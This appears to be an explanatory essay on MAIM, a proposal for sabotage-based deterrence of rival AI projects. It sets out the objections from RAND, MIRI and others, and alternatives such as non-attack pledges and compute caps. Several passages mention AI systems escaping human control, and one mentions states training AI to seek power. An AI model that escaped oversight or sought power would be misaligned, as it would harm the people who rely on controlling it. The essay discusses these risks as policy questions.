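# Sabotage-Based AI Deterrence as a Foundation for AI Treaties: The Objections and the Replies

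## Mutual sabotage threats and the treaties they are meant to lead to

Sabotage-based deterrence means discouraging a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project by threatening to disrupt or destroy it. Its best-known form is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the paper, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

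Proponents of sabotage-based deterrence expect great powers, chiefly the United States and China, to see a rival's sole possession of highly advanced AI as a threat to their survival, and to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. They also expect that the fear of sabotage could slow the race long enough for states to begin inspecting one another's projects and eventually accept limits they can enforce. The second expectation depends on the first, because negotiators would have nothing to build on if the stand-off never formed or if it collapsed into war.

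### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence discourages an act by threatening harm in response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, breaks deterrence into parts. The deterrer draws a red line, an act the rival must not commit, and threatens to respond if the rival crosses it. The threat works only if the rival believes that the deterrer is able and willing to carry it out, and that the harm would exceed the gain from the act. The essay's example is Taiwan. The United States tries to dissuade China from invading by threatening possible military intervention and severe economic harm, but it deliberately leaves the red line, the start of a large-scale attack, implicit.

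A deterrer can impose the cost in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so well that an invasion would probably stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain even if the act succeeds, as when a state promises sanctions that would leave a conqueror poorer than before. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory, provided the deterrer can carry it out. MAIM is mostly a denial strategy, because sabotage would stop the rival's AI project before it finishes.

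The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. The usual example is a missile submarine, which can fire from hiding even if the enemy has destroyed every silo on land. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that MAD depends on: a nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who fired, enough of the victim's weapons survive, those weapons get through, the weapons are very hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM plainly lacks four of these (the red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

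In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM should not be judged by whether it works like MAD, a parallel they call a teaching device. MAD works through retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because it looks like an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked, so deterrence does not depend on a surviving arsenal or on knowing who struck first. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr accepts this contrast but thinks it counts against MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could profit from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike standing policy.

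That disagreement makes the timing of an attack important. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival who is about to strike, for instance by destroying bombers while their crews fuel them for a raid. A preventive attack aims at a threat that may arise later, for instance by bombing a half-built reactor that might someday supply a weapons program. Writers on MAIM use the two words loosely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja speak of preemption and compare MAIM with American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. By the definitions above, the sabotage described in both papers is preventive, since an unfinished AI project is not an attack in progress. Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute this, because they hold that states can regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as itself an act of war.

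### What the proposal contains

MAIM is part of a three-part strategy. The second part, nonproliferation, would keep advanced chips and model weights (the files that hold a trained AI system) away from terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks argues that non-state groups, unlike great powers, cannot be reliably deterred. The third part, competitiveness, would strengthen the nation's AI capabilities, including domestic chip manufacturing.

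A state responds under MAIM when it judges a rival's AI project to be destabilizing. It may fear that the developer will keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or that the developer will lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. The threatened state need not decide which is more likely before it acts. The most specific red line proposed is an intelligence recursion, which means fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing automated research, and he expects it to last months and be visible enough for rivals to interrupt. He and Khoja distinguish it from AI-assisted research, in which people still do part of the work. MIRI adds that an appendix to the 2025 paper names other "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

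The response follows an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild and covert to severe and open. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage that degrades a training run, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down at each step and lets the deterrer find out whether a mild measure is enough. It also shows resolve, which matters when the rival suspects a bluff. MIRI observes that attacking non-AI targets changes the threat from denial to punishment.

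Left alone, the authors think, such a situation would be dangerous, and they recommend several measures to steady it:

- States should say which projects they would find intolerable, explain how they would respond, and keep revising both through official and unofficial talks.
- They should site AI data centers far from cities, so that a physical strike would put fewer civilians at risk.
- They should avoid drastic hardening, that is, protecting AI projects by defending, burying, dispersing or securing them to a degree that a rival would read as escalation. The authors want AI companies to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders from stealing model weights, but they think that security capable of stopping a superpower is much less important.
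- They should open their data centers to some outside scrutiny. One version uses AI inspectors: a program examines a rival's code and reports a single bit, compliant or not, so that the inspected state gives away little else.

The advice against hardening AI projects is the oddest of these to a newcomer, since it asks each government to leave some of its most valuable assets exposed. It follows from the logic of denial. If one side's projects were safe from sabotage, the other side's threat would be empty, and the defenders expect that the state without a working threat would panic or consider war. They also oppose a crash American program to build superintelligence, an "AI Manhattan Project", because rivals would easily find its data centers and sabotage them.

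### From threats to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as starting with what each state can do alone and developing into international verification, meaning checks on whether a state is doing what it declared or agreed to do. Their account and the original paper's together describe four successive steps.

1. Each state spies on rival projects and prepares to disrupt them. This requires no treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it part of the ordinary work of intelligence agencies and cyber commands.
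2. States use the threat as leverage to see inside one another's projects. A government that could wreck a rival's data center can demand inspection of it, and need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary states to prefer mutual visibility to a blind race.
3. States turn this visibility into routine verification. They check where advanced chips are and let AI-assisted inspectors into data centers, and these checks supplement the earlier mix of espionage and sabotage.
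4. States agree on limits and can enforce them. A halt to some kind of development becomes acceptable because each side can detect a breach and disable the offending project. With that in place, negotiators can add finer restrictions than a ban on recursion.

The threat of sabotage remains throughout this scheme, standing in for an agreement at the first step and enforcing one at the fourth. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for "some years", until states can move to something more verifiable. They give no timetable for this and do not draft the terms of an eventual treaty, but they offer a negotiated halt as an example of what it might contain. They also allow that a state could stop at the first step, which they call a more minimal and less stable form of MAIM.

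An older proposal starts with a treaty and then uses force against violators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in a 2023 article in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead expect the threat of force to produce the conditions for agreement, so they need to explain how the threat would lead to a treaty. Critics doubt that the stand-off would last long enough to negotiate one. They also say that the threat would make preventive attacks more acceptable, reward states that hide their projects and leave negotiators without a clear limit. MIRI also calls the move from threats to inspection circular.

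### The forecast and the recommendation

MAIM refers to two claims. The descriptive claim is that a stand-off of this kind will arise anyway, because states will act to stop a rival from pulling ahead. The normative claim is that states should preserve the stand-off and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were making, and chose to test only the descriptive one. A commenter who defended the proposal under their article conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer and suggested a way to divide it.

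On that commenter's reading, the descriptive part concerns current facts about AI development. Large projects need so much compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI) in so few places that a capable state can watch and cripple them, and a wide gap in capabilities would give it a reason to. The normative part says that states should keep their projects mutually vulnerable even as those facts change, for instance if training comes to need less concentrated compute or if governments begin to build underground. A state could impose some of this alone, by threatening any large buried data center, but the commenter wrote that other parts need the rival's consent. The recommendation therefore already includes a modest arms-control bargain, well before the treaties it is supposed to lead to.

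The two sides often talk past each other because one is discussing the forecast while the other is discussing the recommendation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a state that halts its program loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied mainly that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless: early interventions would show it which methods its rivals feared most, and would push it toward safer ones. That is a defense of the policy, and the objection was to the prediction. (They do add that they don't believe a state would race on in the face of such a response.)

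When Rehman and colleagues warned that poor intelligence could prompt premature attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM did not create it. This may be correct as a forecast, but whether governments should adopt the threat of sabotage as doctrine depends on whether doing so reduces or increases the danger.

The hope that a stand-off will lead to treaties is a third claim, and it does not follow from either of the others. A stand-off might form by itself and never produce an agreement. States might also be wise to preserve one purely to buy time, even if no treaty followed.

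### The exchange so far

The US think tank RAND published a commentary by Rehman and two colleagues on March 13, 2025, within days of the original paper. It contained much of the later criticism in outline. According to Mazarr, they argued that neither country could credibly threaten hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that there was no obvious threshold for attacking, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MIRI's essay, published on April 11, agreed that states would not accept unrestricted AI development by their rivals. But it argued that the threats were too weak and the red lines too late, and it proposed drawing the lines much earlier, at chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centers. Wildeford and Delaney built on the RAND commentary in a piece written sometime before September, when Hendrycks and Khoja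 answered them.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, August 14, 2025), one of the main critiques of MAIM, argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM requires. The main defense, a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja published on September 22, addresses this objection along with the others. Both essays appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits and his center funds.

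*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) appeared two days after the reply. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, and RAND jointly commissioned the volume's papers, which cover the wider contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across most tasks. The contributors consider, among other things, whether the greater risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

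The critics then began offering their own plans. Early in 2026, Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants the United States to harden and disperse its AI infrastructure, roughly the opposite of MAIM's advice. On April 27, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) set out a related RAND plan to deter AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mueller and Mazarr had both signed the March 2025 commentary.

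## The case for starting with threats

Defenders of MAIM start with threats because they think governments will make them whatever anyone advises, so the only open question is how orderly those threats will be. Hendrycks and Khoja give the fullest version of this argument. Hendrycks had put parts of it more bluntly in a March 2025 podcast interview for the national security site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025).

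### The premises and the conclusion

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all the others. Superhuman AI scientists might quickly give it new "superweapons", some of which could undercut nuclear deterrence itself. Hendrycks's examples are AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that an attacker can see missile submarines, and AI that designs a good shield against ballistic missiles. He and Khoja care less about any one weapon than about how fast such a state could invent and field the next. They argue that rivals can bear most military disadvantages but could not bear this one.
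2. Rivals cannot trust a promise not to use it. Russia, in their example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. If sole possession really brings dominance, nobody would have the power to punish a broken promise.
3. Intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Hendrycks asked his interviewer to imagine OpenAI, which he credited with about 200 researchers, running 100,000 world-class AI researchers at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that is the labor of ten million people, though extra researchers do not bring extra computers for their experiments. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".
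4. Rivals can find the leading projects and disrupt them. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a government cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Repairing all this would take a long time and slow the developer down. Hendrycks doubts that a government could even keep such a project secret, because satellites would spot the construction and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing.

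A government with the motive and means for sabotage will threaten it only if it recognizes that it has both. Wildeford and Delaney, along with David Abecassis of MIRI, doubted that states have enough foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many American security analysts already know these arguments, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They offer no evidence about the Chinese analysts. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar yet. This seems to conflict with the original paper, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote that MAIM already describes the strategic position of the AI superpowers. The two statements are compatible if they meant only that each side's projects are already vulnerable, in which case the threats themselves were still a prediction.

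The defenders conclude from these premises that a race to superintelligence will bring attempts at sabotage with or without a doctrine. They call the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments act on poor information and without agreed signals. This could lead to war, which a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The MAIM paper recommends a structured alternative, with measures such as declared red lines and gradual escalation.

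The choice is this narrow only if some state makes a bid for dominance and its rivals see it as one. If that state could be talked out of the bid, or its rivals could be reassured about it, there would be other options.

### Why the threat comes before the treaty

The argument about treaties starts with enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja say wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. Hendrycks and colleagues had called such a moratorium "toothless". Militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks also told Lawfare in March 2025 that competitive pressure largely determines what AI companies do, and that people worried about AI should lobby their governments rather than the companies.

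Enforcement requires verification, and the defenders think governments have little reason of their own to build it. A state that opens its data centers accepts intrusion now for a safety benefit it may never notice. If that state fears sabotage, however, it gains by showing that its project is harmless, and the state making the threat gains by learning what it would be attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", meaning that governments would accept inspections to protect their own security, without having to trust one another first. They add that deterrence could push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit both sides.

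Hendrycks cites the Cold War as a precedent. He says the United States and the Soviet Union competed throughout, yet reached agreements and eventually stopped trying to gain a nuclear monopoly over each other. He points to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty shows that rivals can come to value being observed, but it is a poor guide to timing. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, the Soviet Union rejected it, and governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The defenders want MAIM to work much faster.

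Hendrycks also sketched what an agreement would allow. The superpowers would keep competing in robotics, chip manufacturing and drones while blocking one another's attempts at superintelligence. They might permit superintelligence much later, under a multilateral arrangement or one that clearly shared the benefits, so the pathway need not end in a permanent ban.

Many people who reject MAIM accept that a treaty must ultimately be backed by force. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter of the Perry World House volume, lists escalating penalties for breaking international safety standards: loss of chip exports, tariffs, embargoes and, as a last resort, the threat of military action by a coalition. He distinguishes this last resort from a preemptive strike because the coalition would be punishing the breach of a well-defined standard, whereas states are drawn to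 preemption partly because no such standard exists. In his scheme, governments write the rules before anyone threatens to enforce them.

The case for starting with threats therefore rests on the forecast that states will make them anyway and the claim that nothing else would persuade governments to adopt verification, rather than on the need for enforcement. Both the forecast and the claim depend on how much a state has to fear from a rival that gets superintelligence first.

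### Whether superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the premise that sole possession brings dominance. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he cites the MAIM paper as an example of the view that AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons did. He argues that AI, including AGI and superintelligence, will not undo what nuclear weapons did.

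Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon thinks nuclear weapons mainly changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 such a country would have been nearly helpless without a powerful ally. A nuclear arsenal would protect a state that lost the AI race in the same way. Even if the winner's economy grew enormously and its drones won every battle, invading a rival that could still destroy some of its cities would be too dangerous.

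To escape this, the winner would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival completely or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds. The target could also respond by adding decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks or letting a coin toss decide how it attacks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. He considers perfect missile defense even harder, since an attacker can use unpredictable flight paths or means of delivery other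 than missiles.

Fearon also objects to the method used in some of the debate, which he compares to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if writers may credit AI with any power that physics allows, then no policy can answer the threat, and the only rational course would be to destroy advanced AI work everywhere. Racing would not make sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with such power. He would rather ask what a superintelligence could not do.

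He concedes that AI might weaken nuclear forces as states now deploy them, that the scramble to restore them could be dangerous, and that AI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He takes no considered position on whether AI systems might themselves threaten security, so he does not address the defenders' other reason for sabotage, the fear that a rival will lose control of the AI it builds.

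Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before the volume appeared and do not answer Fearon. But Hendrycks had already replied to this kind of doubt in general terms. He said that anyone who expects superintelligence to leave the nuclear balance unchanged is betting that extra intelligence will bring few further breakthroughs, and he did not think people would accept that bet. Fearon argues mostly about what is likely, but a government planning for its own survival may also prepare for unlikely outcomes.

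Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A government that wrongly thought its rival was close to a disarming strike might still attack. So the forecast that states will threaten sabotage could hold even if Fearon is right about the technology.

The recommendation would then be harder to defend. If a mistaken fear is the main danger, governments should strengthen their nuclear forces and say publicly that those forces will survive. A doctrine that treats superintelligence as a route to total dominance would help sustain the fear. The path to a treaty would also be weaker, because a state confident that its submarines would survive an attack has less reason to threaten data centers or demand inspections of them.

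### What a lead of six months is worth

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state will get far enough ahead to dominate. In April 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, and they saw no sudden jumps in the previous three years of progress. They also pointed out that China could probably steal an American model, which would keep it competitive even if its own companies fell behind.

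The commenter who defended MAIM under their article accepted part of this, agreeing that neither side would have much incentive to sabotage the other if the gap were sure to stay small. But that incentive depends on the difference in capability, and a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability if progress speeds up. If research ran ten times faster than before, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The commenter also counted theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same argument about speed and conclude that no state can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

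Hendrycks himself relies on the gap being small. He told Lawfare that a crash program no longer looked like a robust strategy because the United States could not count on a substantial lead over China. This is consistent with the fear of dominance only if recursion would end the close competition. Without recursion, two countries that stay within months of each other have little to fear from each other's lead, and so little reason to make the threats on which the treaty argument depends.

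*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that recursive self-improvement might not let one state dominate. Dominance may require a wide margin, such as reaching level 30 while a rival is at level 15, rather than a level of AI that beats everything below it, as advocates of racing imagine. Computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it easier to catch up than to push ahead. AI that improves its own algorithms could outweigh this, but nobody knows whether those gains would shrink too. The paper adds that a recursion fast enough to open a wide margin would raise the risk that its developer lost control, in which case no state would dominate. That risk would give rivals a different reason to intervene.

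Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where companies at the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Companies that cannot keep saboteurs out cannot keep thieves out either, so the weakness that makes the threat of sabotage believable also makes sole possession harder to achieve. A thief would still need the skill and computers to run and improve what it stole, but if it had them, much of the danger that justifies sabotage would go away.

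A six-month lead could still be dangerous, and the defenders are right that a government would be reckless to assume it was harmless. But the same caution applies to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance later than risk starting a nuclear war through sabotage.

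### Deterrence as a way to buy time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence than most critics. They agree that the prospect of a rival's dominance would give states very strong reasons for sabotage or military strikes, and that either could halt work at a data center almost at once. Deterrence might therefore prevent a race, at least for a while. They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were substantial evidence that a catastrophe or an adversary's dominance was imminent. Researchers could use the added time to work on keeping AI under control while governments negotiated, so deterrence and cooperation might make each other more valuable.

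The authors do not expect the delay to last. Algorithms and chips can improve without enormous data centers, and as they do, developers will need less concentrated computing power to pass today's frontier. Deterrence also works only if the main governments already believe in it. If companies learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. The authors also worry that states in a hostile stand-off might train AI systems to seek power over an adversary, though they admit that states would train AI to serve national interests anyway. They cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they warn that too much hostility could destroy the cooperation the delay was meant to allow.

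They also judged in 2025 that no AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving many advanced models away. They argued that a government that prepares for a race may persuade its rival to start one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model their overall argument as a simple game between two states, each of which either races or holds back. The numbers below show what one state gains from each outcome, and only their order matters.

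| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the advocates' version, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a voluntary halt would collapse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches their picture of a moratorium without enforcement. In the other version, a state does best by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt one another. In a stag hunt, the two sides need assurance about each other's intentions more than they need the threat of punishment.

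The change depends heavily on the value assigned to mutual restraint. After lowering the value of racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still had mutual restraint at 3, the same as racing alone. A state therefore lost nothing by racing if its rival held back, and did better by racing if its rival raced. Restraint became the best reply to restraint only when they raised its value to 5, arguing that deterrence and cooperation would reduce the risks. They therefore assume that some such arrangement works, and the game cannot show that it would. The game does make their disagreement with MAIM's defenders more precise. Both sides want to give states a reason to hold back, but the defenders would use the threat of sabotage, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather begin with agreed verification and penalties such as severe economic sanctions.

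## Two other starting points: mutual restraint, and limits on computing power

Among the critics, researchers at RAND would start with mutual restraint, and MIRI would start by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train AI.

The proposals differ because they respond to different fears. The RAND researchers worry most that leaders will start a war because they expect AI to upend the balance of power. MIRI worries most about the AI itself, which it expects to escape human control and probably cause human extinction, no matter which country builds it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about both, so the RAND researchers find MAIM too quick to use force and MIRI finds it too slow.

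### A promise not to attack

Mazarr calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium. It depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, probably over a longer period than some advocates suggest, so that there is no single moment when a state could seize lasting dominance. He also expects progress to be uneven. AI might bring large gains in some fields and much smaller ones in biology, scientific discovery or strategic decisions, where so many causes interact that extra intelligence does not translate directly into results. Even the large gains could take years to matter, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products.

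If Mazarr is right, the United States and China have less to fear from each other than from a series of smaller dangers that threaten both. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might use it to attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause serious harm on its own. In early 2026 he thought the first such event could be months away. Attacking a rival's data centers would do little to prevent these events, since he expects few of them to come from the rival's government.

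The proposal has four elements. First, the two countries would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would make this official doctrine. They could then coordinate on dangers that both fear, such as AI-designed bioweapons, and the United States would limit its use of new AI capabilities so that others did not think it meant to subjugate them. Second, the United States would put much more effort into intelligence on AI, including foreign progress, early signs that a system was out of control, and the source of any attack. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence on rival armed forces. Third, the United States would keep investing in AI and its application so that it never fell decisively behind. Fourth, it would make itself resilient, which Mazarr considers the most important element. This includes protecting AI infrastructure, much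 stronger cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

Mazarr still relies on deterrence. He wants the United States to keep the ability to retaliate with many tools, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence. Under Resilient Equilibrium, a state threatens force to prevent a rival's attack, whereas under MAIM it does so to stop a rival's AI project.

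The forecast's weak point is intelligence recursion, which Mazarr does not discuss and which could end this gradual progress. He concedes that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the facts, and that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything, but he thinks neither government expects one now. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which putting AI to wide use matters as much as having the best model. This suggests that pledges would be acceptable now, when neither side feels cornered, but it is little evidence that they would hold once one side did.

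### Protect, threaten or reassure

Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House volume addresses the same problem more generally. He asks how a state could persuade a rival not to attack its AI projects, and describes three strategies.

A state that chooses to protect and preempt relies on denial. It can intercept attacks, conceal or harden the targets, and build enough spare capacity to recover. But it must pay for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and the protection may slow its own AI progress. An attacker can also look for whatever the state left undefended. Mueller includes striking the rival's offensive capabilities first, which is also meant to reduce the threat but could start a major war between the United States and China.

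A state that chooses to threaten and respond relies on punishment, which may be cheaper, especially for countries that already maintain large armed forces. American nuclear and conventional forces probably deter any large strike on American data centers, and China's forces do the same for China. They are much less effective at deterring small or ambiguous attacks, and least effective when the victim cannot identify the attacker. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects may not be enough either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones.

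A state that chooses to reassure and reward tries to make peace more attractive than attack. Mueller warns of the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their situation was desperate. A Chinese government facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way. The United States could offer joint development, technology exchange or transparency about its projects, or even leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose, an idea Mueller takes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. But reputations change slowly, and governments can abandon their promises. Mueller thinks reassurance is likely to work better in the near term on countries other than China.

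These strategies get in each other's way. A state cannot make its data centers both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and sharing technology makes a rival less suspicious but more capable. Mueller therefore recommends beginning with measures that interfere least with the others:

- The United States should look for weaknesses that invite attack, partly by having experts play the attacker, and get better at identifying who is behind a covert attack.
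- Its government should avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, although companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do the opposite.
- It should talk to China about reducing AI risks and about uses of AI that benefit both.

Mueller also questions whether China wants to sabotage anyone. Its leaders might let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, steal or copy the results, and count on China to put them to better use. Sabotaging those companies would undermine that plan. If China's leaders think this way, only the United States would be willing to take part in the stand-off that MAIM's defenders expect.

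### How far restraint goes toward limits

None of these plans would limit how capable AI becomes. Frelinger and Mueller say that AGI Rideout is not a strategy for restricting the pace of progress or for winning the race. They fear that states will race recklessly in the belief that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the AI industry resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, and give decision makers as many options as possible whatever happens. They also see it as a benefit that the strategy would not disrupt American technological progress.

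Mazarr comes a little closer to limits, because he wants the two powers to cooperate on particular dangers such as bioterrorism. But he also wants the United States to keep up with everyone else, and if China followed the same advice, each country would have to match the other's advances. He had ChatGPT write a summary of the plan, and he quotes it with approval. The summary contrasts the plan with attempts to freeze progress. Mueller's talks with China might eventually lead to limits, but he does not propose any.

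Contributors to the Perry World House volume broadly agree, according to its editors, that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the main reason. Nuclear weapons depend on distinctive facilities that inspectors can watch, but military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. A state could comply with such an agreement and still build superintelligence.

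An agreement between India and Pakistan shows what a pledge like Mazarr's can and cannot do by itself. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and in 1992 they began exchanging lists of the sites. The agreement has outlasted several military crises. It has not limited either country's nuclear program, and both tested weapons in 1998.

### Whether anyone would trust the promise

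The obvious objection to a non-attack pledge is that it is easy to make and a government would be most tempted to break it when it most feared losing. Mazarr accepts much of this. He writes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and describes the pledges as a base for further confidence-building measures. The rest of the plan is meant to help a country survive a broken pledge, with good intelligence to give warning and resilience to limit the damage.

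This answer makes the plan more robust, but a state whose projects can withstand sabotage gains little from a rival's pledge not to attempt it. Mazarr's advice to disperse and conceal AI infrastructure may also make the pledge harder to believe, because a rival would see less of what was going on.

The bigger difficulty for a treaty is that the plan removes the pressure MAIM's defenders were counting on. A government that didn't fear sabotage would need another reason to accept inspections. Mazarr argues, plausibly, that confident states have less reason to start a preventive war, but he does not claim that they would have less reason to build more powerful AI. The plan may be enough if the danger is mainly war, but if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the two countries could keep every promise in Resilient Equilibrium and still end up with a disaster.

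### Limits at the chip factory

MIRI's first alternative, in April 2025, kept the threats but moved the red line back to advanced chip fabrication and the concentration of compute in data centers. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI development, whereas under MAIM it operates while development continues. MIRI acknowledged that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

A month later Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, set out what should replace the stand-off. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work on demand. They would later use it to impose a global halt. Barnett and Scher compared this with a world in which mutual threats of sabotage keep AI progress slow, and rated the risks of each:

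| Risk | Off Switch and halt | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Low | Medium |
| Misuse | Low | Low |
| War | Low | High |
| Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship | Medium | Medium |

These are the judgments of MIRI's researchers, and the comparison is a little unfair to sabotage. A halt looks safe partly because the ratings seem to assume that states have agreed to one, and they list the difficulty of reaching that agreement separately as a drawback. The researchers credit the sabotage scenario with slowing AI and needing little cooperation. They also ask how states could move from sabotage to a halt, and suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or a share in AI's benefits might help. So they do not rule out reaching a halt through mutual threats, and one of their suggestions resembles Mazarr's pledge.

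### The draft agreement

Drafts of a compute treaty existed before MAIM. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a "Moratorium Threshold", an amount of computing power that states would promise not to exceed. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is much more detailed, with a full draft of fifteen articles.

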